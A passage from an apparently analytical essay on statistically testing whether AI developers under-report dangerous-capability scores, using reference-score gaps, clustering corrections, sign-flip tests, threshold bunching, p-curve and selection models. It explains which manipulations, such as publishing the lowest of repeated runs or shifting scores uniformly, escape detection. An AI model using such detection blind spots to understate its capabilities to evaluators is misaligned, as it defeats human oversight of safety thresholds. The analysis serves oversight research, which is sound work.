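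If an outside evaluator uses the developer's harness, the test can't detect under-reporting caused by weak elicitation. A poor harness makes both scores too low, so the gap between them will be near zero. The comparison could still detect a developer that published the lowest of several runs or altered a score.

A public standard harness has the same limitation. Epoch AI says that harnesses such as mini-SWE-agent are usually good enough for comparing models, but it recommends leading products such as Claude Code for measuring how capable a model can be, which is the aim of dangerous-capability tests.

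## Why do more scores from the same developers add so little?

With an elicitation spread of 10 points, 31 pairs of scores are enough to detect a 5-point bias only if the gaps are independent, and gaps from the same report usually aren't. If gaps from one report have a correlation of 0.5, ten or even a thousand of them carry about as much information as two independent gaps.

### What the scores in one report have in common

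A team usually uses the same tools and habits for all its tests of a new model. If a developer's team stops runs early, its scores will probably be too low on both long biology tasks and long cyber tasks. If an outside tester stops runs early instead, the gaps between its scores and the developer's will shift the other way.

The model can also cause an error that several scores share. For example, the automated filters on Claude Fable 5 would lower an outsider's scores on both biology and cyber tests, raising all of those gaps.

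The τ-bench experiment by Zhang, Motaali and colleagues shows how this could mislead a tester. One of the four harnesses, react, gave the lowest score for all three models, 20, 20 and 27 points below the tool-calling harness. If a developer used react and an outsider used tool-calling, a tester would see three large negative gaps. Treating them as three independent signs of under-reporting would count one choice of software three times. The experiment is small, and one of the four harnesses would come last for all three models about one time in 16 by chance.

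### The design effect

The intraclass correlation (ρ) measures how alike the members of a group are. It is the variance between groups divided by the total variance. Here each release is a group, and its members are the gaps for its scores. Suppose each gap is the sum of two errors, one shared by the whole release and one specific to that score, and each error has a variance of 62.5. The total variance is then 125, as for the 200-item tests in the previous section, and ρ is 62.5 ÷ 125, or 0.5.

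The variance of a release's average gap follows from the rule for sums. Adding m gaps, each with variance σ², gives m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing the total by m² gives:

variance of the average = (σ² ÷ m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the gaps were independent, the variance of the mean of m gaps would be σ² ÷ m. The design effect is therefore 1 + (m − 1)ρ, and the number of scores needed grows by that factor. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) give the same expression in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, but warn that a model with a single common error is almost certainly too simple, since a common influence can affect some members of a group more than others.

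With ten scores per release and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The tester therefore needs about 170 pairs instead of 31, which means about 17 releases. Even with unlimited scores per release, the tester would still need 16 releases, because the required number falls only to 31 × 0.5 = 15.5.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) describes a trial of breastfeeding support with 20 teams of midwives in each arm. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% would have taken 385 women per arm if the women's outcomes were independent. With a correlation of 0.07 between the outcomes of women with the same team, the trial needed more than 385 × 0.07, or about 27, teams per arm. With 20, it could not reliably detect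 a rise of less than 12 percentage points, however many women each team recruited.

The table shows how many releases are needed, before rounding up, to detect a 5-point bias with 200-item tests and a 10-point elicitation spread. It assumes releases are independent of each other.

| Correlation among gaps | 5 scores per release | 10 scores per release | Unlimited scores per release |
|---|---|---|---|
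| 0 | 6.2 | 3.1 | under 1 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 5.9 | 3.1 |
| 0.25 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 7.7 |
| 0.5 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 15.5 |
| 0.8 | 26.0 | 25.3 | 24.7 |

The correlation can't exceed 0.8 in this example, because a fifth of the variance is sampling noise, which differs from test to test. At a correlation of 0.5, going from five to ten scores per release reduces the number of releases needed by less than two.

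A tester who ignored the correlation would collect too little data and make too many false accusations. Three reports with ten scores each appear to provide nearly the 31 pairs required, but at a correlation of 0.5 they give only 27% power against a 5-point bias. With a design effect of 5.5, the true standard error is 2.3 times what the tester believes, so a test meant to have a 5% false-positive rate would have one of about 24%.

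Correlation also weakens a test of a single report. With five independent pairs, the test could detect a bias of about 12 points, but if the pairs had a correlation of 0.5, the bias would have to be about 21 points.

### How strong is the correlation?

The gaps between developers' scores and reference scores could be almost uncorrelated across benchmarks even if models ranked in the same order on every benchmark. A model's ability raises both scores, so it mostly cancels out of the gap. Epoch AI's median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks is therefore a poor estimate of the correlation between gaps. It reflects that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and Epoch AI warns that comparing models released years apart pushes such correlations up.

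More relevant evidence comes from Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*. They analysed 29,923 runs of 54 models in 13 harnesses on nine benchmarks, and estimated how much of the variation in success came from each source. Some harness effects appear on every benchmark, while others are specific to one. The estimated standard deviations, on the log-odds scale that statisticians use for success rates, are:

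- 0.79 for a harness's general effect
- 0.36 for its additional effect on a particular model
- 0.69 for its additional effect on a particular benchmark
- 0.55 for its additional effect on a particular model and benchmark together

If two parties test one model in two different harnesses, the first two effects recur in every gap and the other two change with the benchmark. Squaring the four numbers gives variances of 0.62, 0.13, 0.48 and 0.30. The first two make up 0.75 of the total 1.53, which implies a correlation of about 0.49. Sampling noise from 200-item tests lowers the correlation to about 0.39, and a bias test with ten scores per release would then need about 14 releases.

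This estimate is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the general effect is 0.06 to 1.74, and varying only that effect across this range changes the implied correlation from 0.15 to 0.80, before sampling noise. Eleven of the 13 harnesses ran on only one benchmark, so the data contain little direct evidence of how a harness performs across benchmarks.

The correlation also depends on which harnesses the two parties use. In the Harbor experiments described earlier, changing the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's scores on some benchmarks and lowered them on others. These changes nearly cancelled out, so its gaps had almost no common error. But GPT-5.4 did much better in its developer's harness on both software benchmarks. A correlation of 0.5 is a cautious assumption for planning, and a tester should replace it with an estimate from the two harnesses actually used.

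Using the same harness throughout would remove most of the error that the scores share, as well as the spread caused by differences in elicitation. Seven scores from a single report would then be enough to detect a 5-point bias in that release, unless the harness itself caused the bias.

### Four developers are a small sample

The 34 releases counted earlier came from only four developers, and a developer may use the same harness and habits for years. The releases may therefore not be enough for a test that needs 17 to 19, even though there are 34 of them. Hardy and colleagues estimate that about five-sixths of the error common to one release's gaps would recur in the next release if neither party changed its harness.

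Suppose that developers' usual practices shift their gaps up or down with a standard deviation of 5 points. This assumption is plausible because, with a 10-point elicitation spread, the same estimates imply about 4.5 points from the developer's choice of harness alone.

With four developers, the average gap then has a standard error of at least 5 ÷ √4, or 2.5 points, however many releases each developer makes. A common bias of 5 points is therefore at most two standard errors from zero. The cut-off is 1.645 standard errors, so more scores from the same four developers can't raise the power above about 64%, the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds −0.355.

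Even 64% is too optimistic, because it holds only if the tester already knows how much developers differ. A tester who has to estimate this from four developers' averages needs Student's t-test with three degrees of freedom, which has a cut-off of 2.353 and lowers the power to about 46%. With five developers the power would be 58%, and reaching 80% would take eight.

Anthropic and OpenAI account for 32 of the 34 releases, which reduces power further. Suppose the variance of 125 consists of 25 from the developer's habits, 37.5 from the release and 62.5 from the individual score, and that each release has five usable scores. Weighting every release equally gives about 40% power to detect a 5-point bias, because Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the average. Weighting every developer equally also gives about 40%, because the single releases from Google DeepMind and xAI then make up half the average.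 The best weighting between these two gives about 47%, if the tester knows all the variances.

If one outsider provides all the reference scores, that outsider's scoring habits shift the gaps for every developer. Adding developers doesn't reduce this error, and the power figures above don't include it.

Other kinds of ranking have similar problems. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard, many of which were variants of a few base models. Treating these variants as independent makes results look more precise than they are.

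### What statisticians advise for few groups

The usual remedy in economics is to calculate standard errors from the groups instead of the individual observations. This works well with many similar groups. *On the Implementation of Approximate Randomization Tests in Linear Models* (Cai, Kim and colleagues, 2021) cites a rule of thumb that fewer than 40 groups is small. MacKinnon and colleagues say there is no safe number. The method can be fairly reliable with 20 groups in favourable cases, but it can fail with 200 in unfavourable ones.

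One very large group is among the unfavourable cases. MacKinnon and colleagues describe a simulation in which one group contained half of the observations. With 201 groups, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% had a true rate approaching 50%. They note that real research on American company law can have a group this large, because about half of all US incorporations are in Delaware. Anthropic accounts for 53% of the 34 releases.

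Newer corrections help, but they also need more groups than a bias test has. *Refined Cluster Robust Inference* (Gafarov and Ura, 2026) proposes one that controlled false positives better in simulations with as few as ten groups.

MacKinnon and colleagues warn that choosing groups that are too small generally produces far too many false positives, and that the problem gets worse as each larger group gains more data. Here the smaller groups are the 34 releases and the larger groups are the developers. Under the assumptions above, a tester who treated the releases as independent would wrongly find an industry-wide bias about a quarter of the time. Each new Anthropic or OpenAI release would make the tester more confident, even though the number of developers stayed the same.

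### Flipping signs

Cai and colleagues describe a test that works with very few groups. To apply it to developers, the tester first calculates each developer's average gap. If there is no bias and the errors are symmetric around zero, each average is as likely to be positive as negative. The tester therefore lists every possible combination of plus and minus signs for these averages and recalculates the overall average for each combination. The p-value is the share of combinations whose overall average is at least as low as the observed one.

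Suppose four developers have average gaps of −8, −6, −5 and −2 points. Their signs can be combined in 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways, and only the actual combination gives an average as low as −5.25. The p-value is 1/16, or 6.25%, which is not significant at the 5% level. It would still be 1/16 if every gap were ten times as large. With four developers, this test can never find significant under-reporting at that level.

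With five developers, the smallest possible p-value is 1/32, or 3.1%, and the next smallest is 2/32, or 6.3%. The result is therefore significant at the 5% level only if all five averages are negative. If developers shared a bias of 5 points and their habits had a standard deviation of 5 points, each average would be negative 84% of the time even with unlimited releases, and all five would be negative only 42% of the time. A two-sided test doubles the minimum p-value, which is why Cai and colleagues say it needs at least six groups to be useful at the 5% level.

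The test doesn't assume a bell curve or require an estimate of how much developers differ, but it does rely on the symmetry assumption. *Randomization Inference* (2024), a review of such tests, explains that they work when flipping the signs would leave the distribution of results roughly unchanged if there were no bias. This assumption is unavoidable with a fixed number of groups, according to *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019), because so few groups cannot give a reliable estimate of the variance.

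Gaps between developers' and outsiders' scores may not be symmetric around zero. Occasional harness failures can produce very large gaps in one direction, and a developer that knows its model well may usually get better scores than an outsider. In that case, gaps would tend to be positive even when developers report honestly, and a tendency to under-report would be harder to detect.

### The industry or one named developer?

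A claim that AI developers generally under-report needs evidence from many developers because it is about the whole industry. If the claim is only that one developer's scores are too low, data from that developer is enough. Its usual practices are then part of what the tester is measuring, so they don't count as noise.

This makes the second claim easier to test. With five usable scores per release and the variances assumed above, each release's average gap has a variance of 37.5 + 62.5 ÷ 5, or 50, around the developer's own long-run average. Detecting a long-run average of −5 points would take 14 releases, including the small-sample correction. If an outsider could match five scores in every release, OpenAI would have just enough releases and Anthropic would have four more than needed, while every other developer in the count would have far too few.

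Such a result would show that the developer's scores are consistently lower than the outsider's, but not why. If differences in habits make honest developers' long-run average gaps vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, about one in six would have a gap of −5 or lower.

Testing several developers also makes a false accusation more likely. If a tester runs a separate test at the 5% significance level on each of four honest developers, and the tests are independent, the chance of wrongly accusing at least one is about 19%, rising to about 34% with eight developers. One significant result among Epoch AI's eight GPQA Diamond tests would therefore have been weak evidence of bias.

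The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of developers. It keeps the chance of any false accusation at or below 5% even if the tests are correlated, as they would be if the same outsider provided every reference score. A stricter cut-off requires more data:

| Developers tested | Significance level for each | Releases needed from each |
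|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 14 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 18 |
| 4 | 1.25% | 22 |

Testing both Anthropic and OpenAI would therefore take 18 releases from each. Anthropic has 18 and OpenAI has 14. Sture Holm's method needs slightly less data. It applies the strictest cut-off only to the developer with the smallest p-value, then loosens it for each developer with the next smallest, stopping at the first result that isn't significant.

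The correction has to count every developer whose gaps the tester examined, including those left out of the publication. A tester who looks at eight developers and then tests only the one with the lowest average still has to correct for eight tests.

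## What can be tested when no independent score exists?

Most scores on dangerous-capability tests have no reference score. Outsiders can still look for suspicious patterns in the published results, using tests that statisticians developed for academic journals. Findings with a p-value below 0.05 are easier to publish, so some researchers try several analyses until the p-value is low enough, which is called p-hacking. Publication bias occurs when researchers don't submit statistically insignificant findings or journals reject them. Both distort the pattern of published p-values, especially around 0.05. In an AI developer's report, a capability threshold can serve the same role as 0.05, because results below it are also the favourable ones.

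### Counting results on each side of a threshold

To run a bunching test, the tester subtracts the threshold from each score, which puts results from different evaluations on one scale. The tester then keeps only the results within a chosen distance of zero, for example 5 points on each side. If developers report honestly, about half of these results should be below zero, so the tester can treat them like coin tosses.

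The test assumes that honest scores vary smoothly, so that a score 3 points below a threshold is about as likely as one 3 points above it. It doesn't require error bars, access to the model or knowledge of how the developer elicited the model's performance.

Suppose manipulation leaves two results just below the threshold for every one just above it. Detecting this excess with 80% power requires 54 results inside the window, by the more precise of the two formulas used earlier for the coin. Detecting a 60:40 split requires 153. The whole-number correction raises these figures to 60 and 163.

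A two-to-one excess of results just below a threshold implies a lot of manipulation. Developers would have to move a third of the results that belong just above the threshold to just below it, or leave out half of them. For a 60:40 excess, they would have to move a fifth or leave out a third.

A developer can easily get a score below a threshold on a small test by rerunning it. By the approximation used earlier for repeated runs, a model with accuracy near 50% that averages 3 points above the threshold on a 40-item test would score below it in about 30% of runs. A developer willing to run the test up to three times would get such a score about 65% of the time.

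The window has to be narrow for the smoothness assumption to hold, but a narrow window contains few results. In *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026), a window of 0.1 on each side of the significance threshold contained three estimates, two on one side and one on the other. Even if all three had been on the significant side, that would happen by chance one time in eight, so no outcome in that window could have been significant. With windows of 0.40 and 0.45, about 69% of the estimates were on the significant side, and the test was significant. With a window of 0.50, the share fell to 61% and the test was no longer significant.

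*Examining publication bias* (Schneck, 2017) measured this trade-off by simulating collections of 100 and 1,000 studies in which some researchers kept collecting new data until they got a significant result. With 100 studies and an average amount of bias, the test had 12.5% power using a window extending 5% on each side of the threshold, and 39% using a 15% window. With 1,000 studies, power rose to about 64% and 69%, respectively. However, the 15% window also flagged nearly 8% of the unbiased collections of 1,000 studies instead of the intended 5%, because the true effects alone could make results more common on one side of the threshold. Schneck recommends the 5% window for large and varied collections.

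An uneven distribution could cause the same problem with AI scores. Suppose higher scores are rarer, so that honest reports have 55 results just below the threshold for every 45 just above it. A test on 153 results would then wrongly indicate manipulation about 34% of the time.

Estimates of how many results are missing also depend on the window. For psychology articles published from 1975 to 2017, *Are most published research findings false?* estimates that 23% of insignificant results were missing with a 1% window, 37% with a 5% window and 42% with a 10% window. Estimates from the 1% window also varied greatly from year to year.

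### The shape of the whole distribution

A bunching test discards most of the data. In *Detecting p-hacking*, Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2021) worked out how p-values should be distributed across their whole range without p-hacking. When a study looks for an effect that doesn't exist, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A real effect makes small p-values more common. Without p-hacking, p-values should therefore become steadily rarer from 0 to 1, with no sudden jumps. For the most common statistical tests, the decline must also level off gradually, and the number of p-values in any range has an upper limit.

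To check each of these properties, a tester usually collects the p-values, keeps those up to 0.15, and sorts them into narrow bins. The tester then checks whether the counts rise where they should fall, jump at 0.05 or exceed the upper limit by more than chance would allow. The simplest version, the binomial test, compares only two neighbouring bins, 0.040 to 0.045 and 0.045 to 0.050, and the second should not contain more results than the first.

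*The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking* (Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich, 2024) measures how often such tests succeed by simulating researchers who manipulate their results in known ways. In one setting, each researcher looks for an effect that doesn't exist and can adjust the analysis for up to three other variables. Half report their first result. The other half either stop as soon as they find a p-value of 0.05 or less, or try every combination of variables and report the smallest p-value. Each sample contained 5,000 p-values, and the tests had a nominal false-positive rate of 5%.

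| Test | Power when manipulators stop at 0.05 | Power when manipulators report the smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial test on two bins | 7.8% | 3.2% |
| Upper limits only | 9.0% | 3.1% |
| Steady decline, using cumulative counts | 18.0% | 0.1% |
| Jump at 0.05 | 26.3% | 4.8% |
| Steady decline, using 15 bins | 59.0% | 3.3% |
| Decline, levelling off and upper limits combined | 70.2% | 4.5% |

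The binomial test did little better than chance even though half of the researchers were cheating. It works when manipulation creates a spike just below 0.05, but most of the methods in these simulations spread the manipulated results more widely. The combined test did much better because it used more of the distribution.

No test in the table could detect researchers who always reported their smallest p-value. This practice shifts the whole distribution of p-values toward zero but leaves it smooth and declining. When researchers instead chose among instruments (variables used to isolate cause and effect), the best test had 95% power to detect stopping once a result reached the significance threshold, but only 14% power to detect reporting the smallest p-value.

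The tests were far better at detecting a sharp cut in which results get published than at detecting a choice among several analyses. When insignificant results were also only a tenth as likely to be published as significant ones, the power of the combined test in the first setting rose to 99.9% for both kinds of manipulation.

These samples were also much larger than any available for AI. Of the 5,000 p-values, the tests used only those up to 0.15, and the 2,500 honest researchers would have contributed about 375 of these. Even so, the p-values used probably outnumbered the dangerous-capability scores that developers have published since January 2025.

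*Meta tests using p-values*, Elliott's summary of this work, points out that low power is consistent with the results of real investigations, which tend to find no p-hacking or only weak evidence of it. Researchers also disagree about some of the tests themselves. Morey and Davis-Stober (2025), in *On the poor statistical properties of the P-curve meta-analytic procedure*, argue that one widely used set of tests, which looks only at significant p-values, lacks the properties its users think it has.

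### Some manipulation leaves no trace

A better test would help only up to a point. Faridani (2025) proves in *When is p-hacking detectable?* that some kinds of selective reporting cannot be detected from the published results, however many there are.

The proof uses an example. Suppose that true effects vary along a bell curve, and that each researcher measures an effect twice and publishes the larger result. Each published result is then one draw from a bell curve (the true effect) plus the larger of two other draws (the noise). In an honest field, each researcher might measure only once, so that the noise is a single draw, while the true effects vary like the larger of two draws. The two fields would then publish identical distributions of results, and nobody could tell from the results alone which field was honest.

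Choosing the largest of any number of results is also undetectable if the true effects include bell-shaped variation with a variance at least as large as the sampling variance. The same applies to choosing the smallest, as a developer does when it runs each test several times and publishes the lowest score. Models differ in ability by tens of points, while the noise in one run of a 200-item test is only a few points, so this under-reporting could easily be undetectable from the reported scores.

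Stopping at a threshold, by contrast, can be detected with a large enough sample. It creates a sudden jump in the distribution of scores, which honest reporting can't produce because random noise smooths the distribution.

Faridani also explains that the required samples are so large because, when true effects vary continuously, a small amount of selection looks almost exactly like a slight change in those effects. A test has useful power only if the share of manipulated results is large compared with 1/√n, where n is the number of results. This threshold is 1.4% for 5,000 results and 17% for 33.

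Faridani's proposed test measures how far published results are from the closest distribution that honest reporting could produce. Given enough data, it detects every kind of manipulation that leaves a trace in the results. It found distortions in all four research designs among 19,155 results from leading economics journals. None of the tests found robust evidence of selective reporting in 17,680 outcomes from large medical trials. Faridani still warns against treating a smooth distribution as evidence of honesty.

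### Estimating how many results are missing

Selection models also estimate how many results went unpublished. Suppose that 100 studies each have a 50% chance of a significant result, and half of the insignificant results stay unpublished. About 50 significant and 25 insignificant results are published, so an outsider sees only the 67% rate of significant results among published studies, not the 50% rate among all studies.

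The step-function model uses the distribution of published results to estimate what share of the insignificant results is missing. It assumes that the true effects follow a bell curve with an unknown centre and spread, and adds sampling noise to predict the distribution of all results, published or not. It then multiplies the predicted number of insignificant results by a weight. A computer searches for the centre, spread and weight that best match the published results. A weight of 0.5 means that half of the insignificant results are missing, and a weight clearly below 1 is evidence of bias.

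Another method, z-curve, fits a curve to the significant results only. It extends that curve to predict how many nonsignificant results there should be, then compares the prediction with the number published. It doesn't assume a particular distribution of true effects, but it does assume that selection for publication depends mainly on whether a result is significant.

*Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (Schimmack, 2026) compared these and four other methods in 5,184 simulated conditions. The conditions varied the number of studies, their sample sizes, the distribution of true effects, the share of significant findings that were false positives, and how results went missing. The biased conditions were designed to remove 70% of insignificant results, either with the same chance for each result (step selection) or with a chance that depended on the study's power (graded selection). The table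 gives the power of the two best methods.

| Selection | False positives among significant results | Method | 100 studies | 300 studies | 1,000 studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | None | Step-function model | 77% | 91% | 95% |
| Step | None | z-curve | 43% | 59% | 83% |
| Graded | None | Step-function model | 37% | 53% | 67% |
| Graded | None | z-curve | 46% | 62% | 74% |
| Step | 20% | Step-function model | 38% | 56% | 58% |
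| Step | 20% | z-curve | 11% | 19% | 41% |
| Graded | 20% | Step-function model | 12% | 10% | 21% |
| Graded | 20% | z-curve | 11% | 20% | 33% |

In the most favourable case, where selection worked exactly as the step-function model assumes, 100 studies gave 77% power. With graded selection and 20% false positives, 1,000 studies gave only 21% power with the same model and 33% with z-curve. Correct assumptions were more useful than a tenfold increase in data, but outsiders can't check them because the results they would need are missing.

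A wrong assumption can also reverse the result. In one of Schimmack's examples, half of the insignificant results were missing, but the model's assumptions about both the true effects and the selection were wrong. It estimated a weight of 1.20, which would mean that insignificant results were more likely to appear than significant ones. The 95% confidence interval, 1.11 to 1.30, did not reveal the error.

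Schimmack concludes that researchers should estimate the possible amount of bias instead of only testing for it. Across the simulations, the step-function model's 95% intervals contained the true amount of bias only about half the time, compared with 97% for z-curve, which Schimmack helped develop. In a collection of 862 results on social priming, the theory that subtle cues influence behaviour, the z-curve interval for the share of insignificant results that were missing ran from 0% to 86%. A bias test's result would have been "not significant", although the data are compatible with severe bias.

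### Applying the tests to AI developers' reports

The bunching test is the easiest of these methods to apply to AI scores. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, one in ten falls within 5 points of its threshold. A tester would then need about 540 published scores with known thresholds to detect a two-to-one excess, and about 1,530 to detect a 60:40 excess.

The 34 releases counted earlier contain about 330 results by a generous estimate, and many of those have no published threshold. If they all had one, about 33 would fall inside the window. A test on 33 results could detect only an excess of about 2.5 to 1, which would require developers to move about 40% of the results just above a threshold to below it. If developers publish 25 to 30 reports a year with ten such results each, the total will reach 1,530 results in about 2031.

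The figure of one score in ten is a guess. Six of the results discussed earlier have published thresholds (five for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one for Claude Opus 5.5). None would be in the window, because even the closest was 6.7 points below its threshold. Models that are far from dangerous should score below the thresholds, so it is no sign of manipulation that all six are on the favourable side. A tester who ignored the window could mistake it for one, because the chance of six favourable results would be one in 64 if both sides were equally likely.

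The test needs far fewer scores when manipulation is thorough. Suppose a developer takes 10 points off every score that would land up to 10 points above a threshold. If scores are evenly spread, this changes one score in ten, and every result in the window falls below the threshold. Five results are then enough for significance, since the probability of five heads in a row is 1/32. About 66 published scores would give an 80% chance of having at least five in the window. A comparison with reference scores needed 674 pairs to detect the same pattern from the average gap.

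However, an honest developer can also produce too few results above a threshold, because it may stop running a test once a model has crossed the threshold and the safeguards are in place. Suppose scores on a test rise by 2 points with each release, and the developer drops the test after the first crossing. The window will contain two or three results below the threshold and one above it, which looks like a two-to-one excess. A tester could avoid this by counting only evaluations that the developer kept running after a crossing, but this would leave even fewer results.

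Tests on the distribution of p-values are harder to transfer to evaluation reports. A tester with error bars could calculate, for each score, a p-value for the claim that the model is below its threshold. A score exactly at the threshold has a p-value of 0.5, so a developer that compares the score itself with the threshold would create a jump at 0.5. The test would have to look there instead of at 0.05.

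The rule that honest p-values become steadily rarer as they rise can also fail for such claims. Elliott and colleagues show that p-values can become more common as they rise if many true values lie on the wrong side of the line being tested, which here would mean that many models really are above their thresholds. An honest developer with several dangerous models could then fail a test that checks whether p-values become steadily rarer.

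Selection models need error bars as well as thresholds, and developers often publish neither. If they published both for all 330 results, the sample would be about as large as the 300-study samples in Schimmack's table. Power in those samples ranged from 10% to 91%, depending on how results went missing and on the true effects, and nobody knows which of those conditions is closest to AI evaluations.

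All these calculations treat the results as independent. Correlation between results from the same release may matter less here than in a comparison with reference scores, because a report with ten results would have only about one in the window. But an excess would still mostly be evidence about Anthropic and OpenAI. Successive models from one developer may also get similar scores on the same test, so two results just below the threshold may not be fully independent evidence.

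### Private thresholds, coarse scores and uniform shifts

A tester who doesn't know a threshold could look for bunching at several plausible values, such as 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. With nine separate tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 37%. Bonferroni's correction would hold that chance to at most 5%, but the tester would then need 100 results around each value, rather than 54, to detect a two-to-one excess.

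Guessing the threshold wrongly also weakens the test, because there is no reason for results to bunch at the wrong value. If the tester guessed wrong for a third of the results in the window, a two-to-one excess at the true thresholds would shrink to about 61 to 39. Detecting this smaller excess would take 124 results instead of 54.

Developers can also change their thresholds. If a model scores 52% against a threshold of 50% and the developer then raises the threshold to 60%, the score is 8 points below the new threshold and falls outside the window, so the test misses the change. A tester should use the threshold that was in force when the developer ran the evaluation. Results from before and after a policy change, such as Anthropic's in 2026, may not belong in the same test, because the incentive to stay below the threshold may have changed.

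Rounding causes false alarms in tests for p-hacking in academic data. In a set of nearly 50,000 results from economics journals, Elliott and colleagues found 427 with a test statistic of exactly 2, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.046, just inside the significant range. Four of their six tests found signs of p-hacking in the original data. After a correction that spread the rounded values out at random, none did in the full sample.

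AI scores are also coarse because many tests in these reports have few items. On a test with 30 trials and a threshold of 20%, a window of 5 points on each side contains only three possible scores: 16.7%, 20% and 23.3%. Suppose these are equally likely. If a model has to exceed 20% to cross the threshold, two of the three scores count as below it, and honest reports will show a two-to-one excess of scores below the threshold. If reaching 20% is enough, two of the three count as above, and the same amount of manipulation could go unnoticed. The tester would have to calculate what share of honest scores should fall below the threshold for each evaluation, instead of assuming one half.

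A developer could publish many accurate scores from tests that are too easy or too hard without adding one to the window. On a saturated test, the leading models score close to the maximum, as they do on some public biology benchmarks, so their results are far above any threshold set lower on the scale. If every model scores near zero, the results are far below any threshold set higher up.

No bunching test can detect a uniform shift, the form of under-reporting that comparisons with reference scores detect most easily. Suppose that honest scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the threshold is 50, and a developer reports every score 5 points too low. In the window from 45 to 55, the scores above the threshold drop below it and replace those that were there, which leave the window. Scores between 55 and 60 drop to between 50 and 55, so the window contains as many results on each side as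 before. The overall share of results above the threshold falls from 50% to 45%, but an outsider could recognise 45% as too low only by knowing how the models really perform.

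## Can bias be told apart from honest but weak testing?

Comparing published scores with reference scores can reveal a uniform shift but not its cause. Suppose a developer's scores are on average 12 points below an outsider's. The developer may be shading its results, meaning that it lowers them on purpose because low scores suit it, for example by publishing the worst of several runs or choosing a poor harness. The same negative gaps would appear if its staff honestly tested everything with the same mediocre tools.

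Biased testing and honest but weak testing both count as under-reporting as defined at the start. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to accuse a company of misconduct, but it matters little for a decision about safeguards, because the published score is too low either way.

### What more data cannot settle

A test lacks power when it has too few scores to separate a real effect from chance, and more scores fix that. Lack of identification is a different problem, in which even unlimited data would fit several explanations equally well. In *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, a survey of how economists deal with this problem, Molinari (2020) separates the two by first asking what a researcher could learn from knowing the distribution of the data exactly. Often the researcher could learn only a range of values that would all produce the same data.

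For shading, the range comes from a subtraction. The shortfall is the gap with its sign reversed:

shading = average shortfall − shortfall from honest differences in testing

If the average shortfall is 12 points and honest differences could explain anything from 0 to 15, shading lies between −3 and 12 points, a range that includes zero. A negative value would mean that the developer exaggerated its scores but weak testing more than cancelled this out. An allowance of 15 points isn't excessive, since a model's scores in its best and worst harnesses differed by 4 to 23 points in one of the experiments described earlier.

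Sampling error widens the range further. When the range is wide, the true value can be close to only one end, so the problem is effectively one-sided, as Stoye (2020) explains in *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters*. A 95% interval therefore extends each end by 1.64 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96. The table assumes independent gaps on 200-item tests with a 10-point elicitation spread.

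| Pairs of scores | Standard error of the average gap | 95% interval for shading |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 2.0 | −6.3 to 15.3 |
| 310 | 0.6 | −4.0 to 13.0 |
| 3,100 | 0.2 | −3.3 to 12.3 |
| Unlimited | 0 | −3 to 12 |

A hundred times as much data shrinks the interval from about 22 points to 16, and no amount will get it below 15. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) uses "ignorance region" for a range that leaves out sampling error, like the last row, and "uncertainty region" for one that includes it, like the other rows. Much of the medical and economic literature on such bounds reports the first and neglects the second. A bias test that gave only an ordinary confidence interval would make the opposite mistake, because that interval accounts only for sampling error. With 3,100 pairs, it would run from 11.6 to 12.4 points and look misleadingly precise.

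The allowance for honest differences also limits what a test can detect. A tester who allows 15 points can infer shading only from an average shortfall above 15. If the two parties in fact test equally well, no sample would be large enough to detect 14 points of shading. Shading of 20 points would exceed the allowance by 5, and detecting that excess would take the usual 31 pairs.

Only further assumptions can narrow the range. Molinari's approach is to begin with the data alone, add assumptions step by step, and report what each does to the range. Here is how that might look for the 12-point shortfall, with illustrative limits:

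| What the tester assumes | Honest differences could explain | Possible shading |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how the parties test | Any amount | Any amount |
| Harness experiments set the limit | 0 to 15 | −3 to 12 |
| Also, the developer doesn't exaggerate these scores | 0 to 12 | 0 to 12 |
| Published settings rule out the largest differences | 0 to 8 | 4 to 12 |
| Both parties used the same harness and settings | 0 to 2 | 10 to 12 |

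Only the last two rows exclude zero. The last row also changes what the tester is measuring, because a deliberately poor harness would now lower both scores. Molinari quotes a 1950 warning by Koopmans and Reiersøl that researchers should resist choosing a model in order to make a quantity identifiable. The same warning applies to choosing one of these assumptions because it settles the case.

### Nobody has the true score

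So far the outsider's score has served as the standard, but the outsider may be testing badly too. Suppose the developer gets 50, the outsider gets 55 and the model could reach 65 if tested well. The gap is −5, although the developer's score is 15 points too low, because the gap doesn't include the 10 points that both parties missed. If the outsider had got only 45, the gap would be +5, and the developer would seem to be exaggerating even though its score was still 15 points too low.

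The +10-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond has this weakness. Epoch AI notes that people who run benchmarks often don't report their prompt or temperature, which makes such differences hard to trace. If Epoch AI's settings were weaker, Anthropic could have reported a score almost 10 points lower and the gap still wouldn't have been negative.

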